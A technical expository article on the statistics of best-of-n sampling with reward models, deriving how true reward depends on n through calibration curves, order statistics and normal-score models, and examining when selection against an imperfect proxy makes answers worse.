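# When picking the best-scored of n samples stops helping: how true reward depends on n

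## Best-of-n selection and the statistics of a maximum

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a second program scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. That number may represent human preference or, in mathematics and coding, correctness (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). Although the method is simple, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which it matched or outperformed reinforcement learning, and notes that Meta used it to produce training targets for its Llama 2 models.

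Anyone who uses the method has to choose n, because each extra response takes computing time. The score is also an imperfect measure of quality, so beyond some n, extra responses can stop helping or start to make the selected response worse.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic word problem and n = 4. The base policy, the language model that writes the responses, produces four solutions independently. The reward model gives them proxy scores S of 0.4, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.2. Each solution also has a true reward R, the quality the user actually wants, which is not used in the selection. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the four values are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Best-of-4 returns the second solution because it has the highest score, even though it is wrong and two of the others are correct. With four new solutions, it might well return a correct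 one. V(4) is the average R of the returned solution over infinitely many such runs, and V(1) is the average R of a single response without selection.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) suggest that S and R differ because good human labels for training reward models are scarce and aims such as helpfulness or safety are hard to express as a number. A single score also has to cover preferences that vary with context and sometimes conflict.

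The expected top proxy score can never fall as n grows, since adding a number to a list cannot lower its maximum. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* describes getting higher expected reward in exchange for more generation. That claim is safe if "reward" means the proxy score S, but it needs a separate argument if it means the true reward R.

### Where the winner comes from

Doubling all the scores, or applying any other strictly increasing function to them, doesn't change which response wins. It is therefore easier to work with a response's proxy rank u, the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If no two responses tie, the rank of a random response from the base policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

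The top rank among n draws is below t only if all n ranks are below t, which happens with probability t^n. Differentiating gives the density of the top rank, n·u^(n−1), and its mean is n/(n+1). (The top rank is the largest of the sample's order statistics, which are its sorted values.) Beirami and colleagues also give a quick way to see why n/(n+1) appears. If we draw n+1 responses, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as an opponent, each response is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). A win here means a higher proxy score, and ties can only lower this probability.

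| n | Mean rank of the winner | Winner from top 10% | from top 1% | from top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | 0.996 | over 99.9% | 92% | 23% |

At n = 64, the selected response comes from the top 1 per cent of scores about half the time. *Whether or Where?*, a preprint by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), bases its argument on this figure, because common tests of reward models average over all responses. Suppose every response in the top 1 per cent is wrong and the scorer is sensible everywhere else. The defect would barely change the result of a test that weighs all responses equally, yet best-of-64 would return a wrong answer at least 47 per cent of the time.

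### The quality that travels with the top score

Best-of-n ranks samples by their score in order to find one with high true reward. Statisticians studied this kind of selection long before language models existed. If n pairs (X, Y) are sorted by X, the Y paired with the r-th smallest X is called the "concomitant" of that order statistic. In *Order Statistics and Nonparametric Statistics*, his final report on research funded by the US Army, Herbert A. David (1978) says that he named these quantities and first studied them as a class. He describes two applications. One is to take an inexpensive measurement of many items and use the ordering to choose a few for an expensive measurement. The other is to predict a candidate's rank on a later test from their rank on an earlier one. Khaledi and Kochar (2000), in *Stochastic Comparisons and Dependence among Concomitants of Order Statistics*, trace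 the literature to a 1973 paper by David and 1974 work by Bhattacharya, and give the alternative name "induced order statistics".

The true reward of the returned response is the concomitant of the highest proxy score, and V(n) is its mean. Because the draws are independent, a winner with a score of 2.1 has the same distribution of true reward as any other response with that score, whatever the value of n. So V(n) depends only on the distribution of the winning score and the average true reward at each score. The calibration curve Q(u) expresses that average as a function of proxy rank u instead of score.

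Khaledi and Kochar use this to prove that if the average of Y never falls as X rises, the expected concomitants never fall as the rank rises. This is because the expected concomitant is the average of a nondecreasing function of the r-th order statistic, and higher order statistics tend to be larger. The same reasoning works when n grows, since the maximum of n+1 draws tends to exceed the maximum of n. So V(n) can fall only if average true reward falls as the proxy score rises over some range of scores.

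### The winner's curse, and why it is not a decline

Suppose every response has a true quality of zero, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each. The highest score will average 1.54 with ten responses and 2.51 with a hundred, while the winner's true quality stays at zero. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved the general version for decision-making: the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

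As n grows, the winning score can overstate true reward by more even as selection improves true reward. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a preprint on systems that propose and test changes to themselves, separates the improvement from the overstatement. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, κ the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and h² the fraction of a score's lead over the average that reflects real quality. With fresh test data, the winner is better than the average candidate by h²σκ, and its score overstates its quality by (1−h²)σκ. Both amounts grow with κ, and so with n. For example, suppose true reward and error are independent standard normal variables, so that h² is one half. At n = 10, the winning score averages 2.18 and the winner's true reward averages 1.09. At n = 100, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. Both the overstatement and V(n)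 therefore rise from 1.09 to 1.77.

Many texts confuse the winner's curse with a decline in true reward as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues introduce the curse correctly, through auctions, but then use the same name for a true reward that rises, peaks and collapses. The curse is a gap between the winner's score and its true quality at a single n, whereas a decline is a difference in the winners' quality between two values of n. The gap can change while V(n) stays the same. If we subtract 5 from every score in the last example, the winner's score now understates its quality, but V(n) is unchanged.

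As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with a Bayesian one, which shrinks it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the corrected value still rises with the original score, the correction removes the disappointment, but best-of-n returns the same response as before. The correction changes the choice only where a higher score predicts lower quality, and V(n) can fall only if such a region exists.

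### Correlation, tails and coverage

The usual measure of how well S tracks R is their correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations and ranges from −1 to 1. It is computed over all responses, most of which best-of-n will never return when n is large. S can therefore correlate highly with R and still be badly wrong about the highest-scoring responses.

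What happens at the top depends heavily on how quickly extreme values become rare, both in the true reward and in the error S − R. A light-tailed quantity has extremes that thin out at least exponentially fast; in a heavy-tailed one they thin out more slowly. Four families cover most of the theory:

- **Normal:** the density falls like e^(−t²/2σ²), so the tail is very light, and the largest of n draws grows only like the square root of log n.
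- **Laplace:** the density falls like e^(−|t|/b), a plain exponential on both sides, which puts it on the border of the light-tailed class; the largest draw grows like log n.
- **Student-t:** a bell shape whose tail probability falls like t^(−ν), where ν is the "degrees of freedom". It is heavy-tailed, and the largest draw grows like n^(1/ν).
- **Pareto:** above a minimum m, the probability of exceeding t is exactly (m/t)^α, a heavy tail with no bell attached.

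A value more than 20 units from the center is about 8 times rarer than one more than 10 units away under a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, about 22,000 times rarer under a Laplace distribution with b = 1, and more than 10^65 times rarer under a standard normal. A true reward such as correctness, which can only be 0 or 1, has no tail, so any extreme score is extreme because of the error.

Selection can also return only what the base policy writes, so it is limited by coverage, the probability that the policy writes a good response. If a share p of the policy's responses is correct, n samples include at least one correct response with probability 1 − (1−p)^n, and even a perfect scorer cannot exceed that success rate. If p is 1 per cent and n is 64, the limit is 47 per cent.

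### How far selection moves from the base policy

Researchers often plot quality against distance from the base policy instead of against n. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base policy, taken over the responses that best-of-n returns. The usual formula is log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. To derive it, note that a rank u is n·u^(n−1) times likelier under best-of-n than under a single draw, so the divergence is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n under best-of-n. The formula gives 0.64 at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 4.55 at n = 256. It doesn't depend on the scorer's quality, so selecting with a useless reward model moves the policy as far from the base as selecting with a perfect one.

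The formula is exact if ranks are continuous, with no ties and no response that can turn up twice, as the derivation assumes. For a model with finitely many responses, it is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that treated it as always exact, including the 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a law to measured reward curves. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one preferred. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overstates the divergence when a verifier outputs only pass or fail. Once nearly every selected response passes, more draws change little, and the divergence levels off at log(1/p), where p is the share of responses that pass.

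The formula's error depends on how often responses repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For long answers, where δ might be a millionth, that is a negligible 0.008 at n = 64. If the top-scored response has probability ε and nε is much greater than 1, the overshoot grows roughly like log(nε). Beirami and colleagues saw this with Google's Gemma 9B on prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

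### The shapes V(n) can take

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways the true reward can change as selection grows stronger. The first is worth splitting in two, because a reward that levels off early has different practical consequences from one that keeps rising.

- **Rising:** each extra response helps, if by less and less, and V(n) heads for the best reward available.
- **Levelling off:** V(n) never falls but flattens out short of that best reward.
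- **Peaked:** V(n) rises up to a turning point and then falls, sometimes to below V(1). Khalaf and colleagues call this reward hacking.
- **Dipping first:** V(n) falls at small n and recovers later, which they call "reward grokking".
- **Falling throughout:** a single response, unselected, is the best choice.

Their paper also contains a theorem that V(n) has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded, but this is false as stated. For a counterexample, suppose that responses with ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999 are correct and all others are wrong. Then V(n) = 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n, which is 0.40 at n = 1, rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 by n = 1,000. The proof counts the sign changes of a function that varies with n, but the theorem it applies requires a fixed function. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that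 V(n) has no more turning points than the calibration curve.

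## How average true reward at each proxy rank determines the curve

### Best-of-n as a weighted average

Take one prompt and suppose that no two responses tie. The winner's rank has the density n·u^(n−1) derived in the last section, and responses of rank u have an average true reward of Q(u). V(n) is therefore the average of Q with that density as the weight:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, integrating from 0 to 1.

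In their October 2026 preprint, Gui and colleagues treat this formula as standard, citing Khalaf and colleagues, and derive their other results from it. The calibration curve Q depends on the prompt, the base policy and the scorer, while the weight n·u^(n−1) depends only on n and shifts towards rank 1 as n grows. Two reward models with the same calibration curve on a prompt therefore give the same V(n) at every n.

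The values of V(n) for all n also determine the calibration curve Q. V(n)/n is the average of Q(u)·u^(n−1), which is a moment of Q, and a bounded function on an interval is determined by its full list of moments. So two calibration curves that differ over any stretch of ranks must give different V(n) at some n.

If the system picks at random among responses that tie for the top score, we can handle ties by setting Q across each tied group to that group's average true reward. A verifier that outputs only pass or fail then has a calibration curve with two flat steps. Suppose it passes 20 per cent of responses, and that 90 per cent of the passing responses and 30 per cent of the failing ones are correct. Best-of-n returns a failing response only if all n fail, so V(n) = 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8^n, which is 0.42 at n = 1, 0.65 at n = 4 and 0.88 at n = 16. On a single prompt, a pass/fail verifier can never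 produce a peak, because V(n) moves in one direction from the average of the whole pool towards the average of the responses that pass.

### What one more sample adds

When the model adds another response to the n it has already written, the result changes only if the new response scores higher than the current best. If it does, true reward changes on average by Q at the new response's rank minus Q at the previous best's rank. This difference is the sum of the small changes in Q between the two ranks.

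So consider a single rank u, and write dQ(u) for the change in Q there. (If Q jumps at u, dQ(u) is the whole jump.) This change counts only if the old winner is below u and the newcomer is above it. The first event has probability u^n, because all n earlier responses must be below u, and the second has probability 1−u. The two are independent, so

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n·(1−u) dQ(u).

The factor u^n·(1−u) is small at low ranks, because the best of the first n samples almost certainly ranks above u already, and small near rank 1, because the new sample rarely ranks that high. It is largest at u = n/(n+1), which is 0.8 for n = 4 and 0.985 for n = 64. At n = 64, less than 1 per cent of its total weight lies below rank 0.9, so the shape of Q below that rank has almost no effect on the value of a 65th sample.

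Returns diminish even with a flawless scorer. If Q(u) = u, the gain from one more sample is 1/((n+1)(n+2)), which is 0.033 at n = 4 and 0.0002 at n = 64. For any smooth calibration curve Q, the gain is this quantity times a weighted average of the slope of Q, with most of the weight within a few multiples of 1/n of the top rank. A steeper upward slope there makes the extra sample more useful, and a downward slope makes it harmful, but either effect shrinks roughly as 1/n².

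Integrating the first formula by parts gives V(n) = Q(1) − ∫ u^n dQ(u), where Q(1) is the value Q approaches as the rank approaches 1. For every rank below 1, u^n goes to zero as n grows, so the integral does too, and V(n) tends to Q(1). With enough samples, only the average true reward of the very highest-scoring responses matters. If V(n) is above Q(1) at any n, some finite n is best, because V(n) eventually falls back towards Q(1).

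### A scorer that fails only in its top 1 per cent

Imagine a reward model that ranks responses perfectly, except that the top 1 per cent are worthless, say because they contain a phrase that it badly overrates. Then Q(u) = u up to rank 0.99 and Q(u) = 0 above it. The integral stops at 0.99 and gives

V(n) = n/(n+1) × 0.99^(n+1).

The first factor is what a flawless ranking would achieve. The second is the price of the defect.

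| n | V(n), flawless ranking | V(n), top 1% worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| 32 | 0.970 | 0.696 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.512 |
| 69 | 0.986 | 0.488 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.075 |

V(n) peaks at n = 9 and n = 10, where its values are exactly equal. In the gain formula, going from 9 to 10 samples, the rising part of Q adds 0.99^10 × 0.01, or about 0.009, and the drop at rank 0.99 subtracts exactly the same amount. For each further sample, the drop subtracts more than the rising part adds, and from n = 69 best-of-n does worse than a single unselected response.

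Common summary statistics can be high even when increasing n stops helping. If each response's true reward equals Q(u) exactly, the correlation between proxy rank and true reward is 0.94, and the reward model ranks 98 per cent of random pairs of responses correctly.

If the worthless top share is d instead of 1 per cent, setting V(n+1) equal to V(n) gives (n+1)² × d = 1, so the peak lies near n = 1/√d. This is before a winner from the top share becomes likely, at around n = 1/d, because the benefit of a better ordinary response is already tiny. Near the peak, an extra sample gains about 1/n² from the sound part of the ranking and loses about d from the defect, and these balance at n = 1/√d. The serious losses come when n is on the order of 1/d, and V(n) falls below V(1) at roughly n = 0.69/d. If one response in 10,000 is both top-scored and worthless, V(n) is highest at 99 and 100 samples,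 which tie, but best-of-n doesn't become worse than a single draw until about 6,900.

The square root depends on the shape of Q below the defect. If Q has slope a just below the defect and then drops by J, the same balance puts the peak near the square root of a/(J·d), as long as this is much smaller than 1/d. The peak therefore comes at a smaller n when the scorer barely distinguishes good responses from very good ones (small a).

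### How much a hidden defect can matter

Suppose two calibration curves agree everywhere except in the top share d. They give different values of V(n) only when the winner comes from that top share, which happens with probability 1 − (1−d)^n. When it does, the two average rewards can differ by at most the range of the true reward, its highest possible value minus its lowest. So the two values of V(n) differ by at most

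(reward range) × (1 − (1−d)^n),

which is itself at most the reward range times n·d. Gui and colleagues state this as a lemma about "invisible tails". The bound can't be improved in general: it is reached when one curve has the best possible reward throughout the top share and the other has the worst. In the example above the defect costs 0.095 at n = 10, and the bound is 0.096.

By this bound, if reward lies between 0 and 1, a defect in the top 0.1 per cent can lower V(4) by at most 0.004. But a defect confined to so few responses is hard to find. Someone who labels 100 random responses to a prompt has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none from the top 0.1 per cent, yet with n = 1,000 the selected response comes from there 63 per cent of the time. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of responses can guarantee that V(n) keeps rising once n exceeds the size of the pool, and they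 advise against extrapolating a rising curve past that point.

The argument applies to improvement as well as to reward hacking. The unseen top share might have excellent true reward, in which case V(n) could flatten or fall over the range of n tested so far and then rise at larger n.

### How many times V(n) can turn

The gain formula relates the shape of V(n) to the shape of Q. Gui and colleagues use it to prove the limit mentioned earlier, that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. A turning point of Q is a rank at which it stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse. If V(n) and Q have the same number of turning points, they also rise and fall in the same order.

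**If Q never falls, V(n) never falls.** The last section showed this by comparing maxima. It also follows from the gain formula, since none of its terms can then be negative.

**If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak.** Let c be the rank at which Q peaks. Dividing the gain by c^n doesn't change its sign, and it leaves two parts:

- the rising part, A = ∫ (u/c)^n·(1−u) dQ(u) over ranks up to c;
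- the falling part, B = the same integral over ranks above c, with the size of each fall counted as positive.

The gain from an extra sample has the sign of A − B. As n grows, A never increases because u/c is at most 1 in the rising part, and B never decreases because u/c is greater than 1 in the falling part. Once A − B is zero or negative, it stays that way, so if one extra sample doesn't help, no later one will. If Q falls strictly from some rank to the top, B grows without limit while A does not, so the curve peaks at a finite n.

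For more turning points, the proof is by induction. Laguerre used the same argument for Descartes' rule of signs, which limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have. We let n be any positive real number, divide the gain by c^n again, where c is now the last turning point of Q, and differentiate with respect to n. This multiplies each dQ(u) by log(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. Rises and falls therefore swap below c, while the stretch above c keeps its direction. The last two stretches now have the same direction, so there is one fewer change of direction. If Q has k turning points, no changes remain after k steps, and the resulting integral is never zero. A smooth function's derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so each step back adds at most one zero. The gain therefore crosses zero at most k times.

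This is an upper limit, and V(n) often turns fewer times than Q. A wiggle in Q at the middle ranks may produce no turn in V(n), because the weights are spread over a wide band of ranks when n is small and are close to zero in the middle when n is large.

### The claim that there is at most one turn

In Theorem 1, Khalaf and colleagues claim that V(n) turns at most once whenever the true reward is bounded, without restricting how many times Q turns. The theorem covers any selection method with a single strength parameter, provided that increasing that parameter shifts probability towards higher-ranked responses in a suitably regular way, as increasing n does in best-of-n.

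The printed proof starts from the derivative of V(n) with respect to n, which is the average over winners of Q(u)·(1/n + log u). For a fixed n, this product changes sign at most once as u increases, from negative to positive, at u = e^(−1/n). The proof then applies a theorem of Samuel Karlin. By that theorem, if we average one function of u over a suitable family of distributions, the average changes sign no more often than the function does. But here the function itself depends on n, and its sign change moves from rank 0.78 when n = 4 to rank 0.96 when n = 26. Karlin's theorem applies to each of these functions separately, so it doesn't limit how often the derivative changes sign as n varies. The proof by Gui and colleagues avoids this problem because the function they average, dQ, is the same at every n.

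The step function at the end of the last section already contradicts the theorem, but one might suspect that its jumps are to blame. The following smooth curve, which comes from neither paper, removes that doubt and is easy to check by hand:

Q(u) = u − u^10 + u^100.

It always lies between 0 and 1. It rises to 0.70 at rank 0.77, falls to 0.28 at rank 0.97 and climbs to 1 at the top. Since the integral of n·u^(n−1)·u^k is n/(n+k),

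V(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100).

| n | 1 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 64 | 100 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.419 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.447 | 0.510 | 0.581 | 0.753 | 0.918 |

V(n) peaks at n = 4, falls to a low at n = 26 and then rises towards 1, exceeding its earlier peak value from n = 85. V therefore has two turning points, as many as Q has and one more than Theorem 1 permits. Someone who stopped as soon as an extra sample failed to help would stop at 4 samples and miss the better results at several hundred.

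For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if Q turns at most once, because V(n) cannot turn more often than Q. That condition may be reasonable for many reward models, and it holds by construction in the same paper's synthetic experiments, where the proxy is wrong only above a chosen score. But it is an assumption about the scorer and needs checking. Neither the June 2025 preprint nor the slides that Khalaf and colleagues prepared for NeurIPS 2025 state it. The slides say informally that the expected true reward "attains at most one extremum", and their method for choosing n relies on this.

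### The four regimes

Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for telling which shape to expect, using only the slope of the calibration curve at its two ends.

| Regime | Slope of Q at rank 0 | Slope of Q at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Reward hacking | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative |

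The column for rank 1 is correct for large n. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) eventually rises if Q is rising at the top and eventually falls if Q is falling there.

The rest of the rule is less reliable. The smooth curve above has slope 1 at rank 0 and slope 91 at rank 1, so the table classes it as monotonic improvement, although V(n) falls by a fifth between n = 4 and n = 26. The slope at rank 0 can mislead even when Q turns only once. Suppose Q rises linearly from 0 at rank 0 to 1 at rank 0.1, then falls linearly back to 0 at rank 1. The table predicts reward hacking with an initial improvement, but V(1) is 0.50, V(2) is 0.37, and every further sample lowers V(n). Best-of-n starts at n = 1, where the weight n·u^(n−1) is the same at all ranks, so the effect of the first extra sample depends mostly on the middle of the curve. The slope at the lowest rank would matter if n could shrink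 towards zero, where the weight concentrates on the worst responses.

The names still usefully describe what V(n) does. Predicting V(n) requires the whole calibration curve, or at least the part above roughly rank 1 − 1/n for the largest n in use, plus enough of the rest to cover smaller values of n.

### One curve for many prompts

People usually report best-of-n results averaged over a set of prompts. The formulas still hold for these averages because V(n) is a weighted average of Q with the same weights for every prompt, so the average of V(n) over prompts can be computed from the average of their calibration curves. Gui and colleagues point out that the averaged curve can have more turning points than any of the individual curves, for instance if easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late.

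The earlier smooth curve is an example, because it is the sum of two simpler ones. Suppose half the prompts have Q(u) = u − u^10, so quality rises with score for most responses but falls to zero at the very top. For these prompts, V(n) peaks at 0.52 when n = 3, then declines towards zero. The other half have Q(u) = u^100, so good responses are rare but get the highest scores, and V(n) rises from 0.01 towards 1. V(n) has at most one turning point for any prompt, but its average over all prompts has two. This average is exactly half the V(n) in the earlier table, so it peaks at n = 4, falls until n = 26, then rises.

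At n = 1,000, V(n) has fallen to 0.01 on the first kind of prompt but is 0.91 on the second, so the average is 0.46. The average is still rising, but that isn't a reason to take more samples on every prompt. Using 3 samples on the first kind and 1,000 on the second would raise the average to 0.71 with about half as many samples. This requires being able to tell the two kinds of prompt apart in advance.

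The ranks must come from comparing responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives every response to an easy prompt a high score and every response to a hard prompt a low one, with only random noise separating responses to the same prompt. If we rank all the responses together, average true reward rises steeply with rank, and the reward model looks excellent. But best-of-n only chooses between responses to the same prompt, so V(n) is flat.

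## Normally distributed scores: a straight relation and a bent one

Researchers rarely know the whole calibration curve of a real reward model, but assuming normally distributed scores gives simple curves with one or two parameters. Let z be the proxy score in standard deviations above or below its average for the prompt, and suppose that z has a standard normal distribution. We can assume this for any continuous score because only the ranking matters, and we can transform the score to be normal without changing the ranking. A score z then has rank Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The results therefore depend on how true reward varies with z.

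### A straight relation

Suppose first that proxy score and true reward are jointly normal with correlation r. If we also measure R in standard deviations from its average, this means that

R = r·z + √(1−r²)·e,

where e is a standard normal variable independent of z. Best-of-n selects on z alone, so the winner's e averages zero, just as a random response's does. The winner's average true reward is therefore r times its average score:

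V(n) = r·M(n),

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. In the original units, V(n) is the average true reward plus r·M(n) standard deviations.

The weights from the last section give M(n) = ∫ z·n·Φ(z)^(n−1)·φ(z) dz, where φ is the standard normal density. For n = 2 this is 1/√π, or 0.564. Larger n usually requires a computer or a table. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a few lines of code that compute 2M(n), the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws. Harter (1961) published the standard table, which according to Royston (1982) is accurate to five decimal places and runs to n = 400. An online table from the University of Washington has a misprint at n = 3, where 0.346 should be 0.846.

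| n | M(n) | V(n), r = 0.3 | V(n), r = 0.5 | V(n), r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.47 |

Every positive correlation gives the same curve at a different scale. V(n) keeps rising as n grows, because a normal true reward has no upper limit. The scale matters a great deal in practice, since picking the best of 5 samples with r = 0.9 gives a higher V(n) (1.05) than picking the best of 1,000 with r = 0.3. If r is zero, V(n) is flat, and if r is negative, V(n) falls from the second sample onwards.

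M(n) grows roughly like √(2 log n) and never exceeds it. This bound follows from the convexity of the exponential function, which makes e^(t·M(n)) at most the average of e^(t·max) for any positive t. That average is at most the sum of the n separate averages of e^(t·z), which is n·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives M(n) ≤ (log n)/t + t/2, and choosing t = √(2 log n) gives the bound. The gap between M(n) and the bound shrinks to zero, but slowly. At n = 10 the bound is 2.15 and M(n) is 1.54; at n = 1,000 they are 3.72 and 3.24.

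Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also reach the jointly normal case, by representing each response as a vector of normally distributed features. The true reward is a weighted sum of some features, and the proxy score adds a weighted sum of other, irrelevant ones. Let q be the standard deviation of the irrelevant part divided by that of the true reward. Best-of-n then achieves a fraction 1/√(1+q²) of what a perfect scorer would achieve, at every n. That fraction equals the correlation r if the relevant and irrelevant parts are uncorrelated, which they assume in their proof but don't state.

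The shortfall from a perfect scorer, (1−r)·M(n), grows with n, and Yu and colleagues use this to argue for a more cautious selection rule. But V(n) also grows with n, so their model of best-of-n cannot reproduce their experiments on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rises and then falls.

### Reward plus normal error

The jointly normal case also arises if the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent normal error, S = R + Z. Let R and Z have mean zero and variances σ² and τ², and let

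w = σ²/(σ²+τ²).

The covariance of R − w·S with S is σ² − w(σ²+τ²) = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so R − w·S averages zero at every score. The average true reward at score s is therefore w·s, where w is the fraction h² from the discussion of the winner's curse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this identity in an appendix, allowing for means other than zero. The score has standard deviation √(σ²+τ²), so multiplying by w gives

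V(n) = M(n)·σ²/√(σ²+τ²).

This is the earlier formula with r = σ/√(σ²+τ²). In the r = 0.3 column of the table, the error's standard deviation is about 3.2 times that of the true reward. Even with that much noise, extra samples always help on average.

Gao and colleagues use the identity to rule out independent normal error as the proxy score's only defect. If it were, true reward would always rise with the proxy score, but in their experiments it eventually fell. Either the error had some other distribution (their appendix also covers error confined to a narrow range, where the identity holds approximately), or the relation between score and quality changed for unusual responses. They think the second explanation is mainly responsible. They give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers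 well past the length at which they stop improving.

### A relation that bends

For V(n) to fall, extra length has to do harm at some point, and not merely stop helping. A simple version keeps z normal but makes the average true reward at score z equal to

z − z²/4.

This rises until z = 2, where it equals 1, and then falls. Only 2.3 per cent of responses score above 2. Averaging over the winner's score gives

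V(n) = M(n) − E[max²]/4,

where E[max²] is the average squared maximum of n standard normal draws. It equals M(n)² plus the variance of the maximum. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, provide a formula for the standard deviation of the maximum, for n from 2 to 100 million:

0.5675 − 0.4205·arctan(0.5556·(log log n − 0.9148)).

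| n | M(n) | E[max²] | V(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.71 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.42 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.47 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.63 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 14.93 | 0.12 |

V(n) peaks near n = 30, when about half of all winners score above 2. It is within 0.005 of its maximum for any n from 25 to 40. Past the peak, V(n) declines slowly because the winning score grows slowly with n. Best-of-n does not become worse than a single draw until n is a little under 50,000.

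The turning point comes roughly where the typical winning score M(n) reaches the score at which quality peaks. If we move that score but keep the same kind of curve, the turning point moves much faster:

| Score at which quality peaks | Turning point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 samples |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 3 | about 500 |
| 4 | about 20,000 |

Someone who tests a reward model only up to n = 100 would therefore see a peak if quality starts to fall at 2 standard deviations, but not if it starts to fall at 3.

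### Why a bend produces a quadratic in √(log n)

The next derivation comes from none of the papers cited here, but it is short enough to check. Let the average true reward at score z be any downward-bending quadratic, a + b·z − c·z², with b and c positive. Then

V(n) = a + b·M(n) − c·E[max²].

Write x for √(log n). For large n, M(n) differs from √2·x by an amount that shrinks to zero, so M(n)² differs from 2x² by an amount that is small compared with x. The variance of the maximum also shrinks to zero, so E[max²] is close to 2x² in the same sense. Substituting gives

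V(n) ≈ a + √2·b·x − 2c·x²,

with an error that becomes negligible compared with x. A quadratic in z has become a quadratic in √(log n). By the same reasoning a cubic in z would give a cubic in √(log n), so the shape of V(n) at large n reflects the shape of the bend.

The approximation locates the peak poorly because M(n) converges slowly to √(2 log n). In the example above, b is 1 and c is 1/4, so the approximate curve peaks where √(2 log n) = 2, at about 7 samples instead of 30. Solving M(n) = b/(2c) with a table gives 27, which is much closer.

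Gao and colleagues fitted nearly the same form, d(α − βd), to their measurements. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and d² is close to log n − 1 for large n. A bent relation could therefore explain their curve, but the resemblance is weak evidence because many peaked curves look quadratic over a limited range.

### A judge aimed at the wrong target

We chose the curve in the bent example by hand. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a similar effect from a model in which the answer the judge scores highest is slightly wrong. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and later at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

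Its "language model" is a Bayesian linear regression trained on noisy examples from a fixed linear rule, the teacher. For a new input, the regression produces a normal distribution of answers with mean m and standard deviation s, and each draw y counts as one response. The true reward is −(y − μ_T)², where μ_T is the correct answer. The judge's score is −(y − μ_R)², where μ_R is the judge's own target, so best-of-n returns the draw closest to μ_R.

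If the judge's target is correct, the expected squared error for large n is

π·s²·e^((m−μ_T)²/s²)/n².

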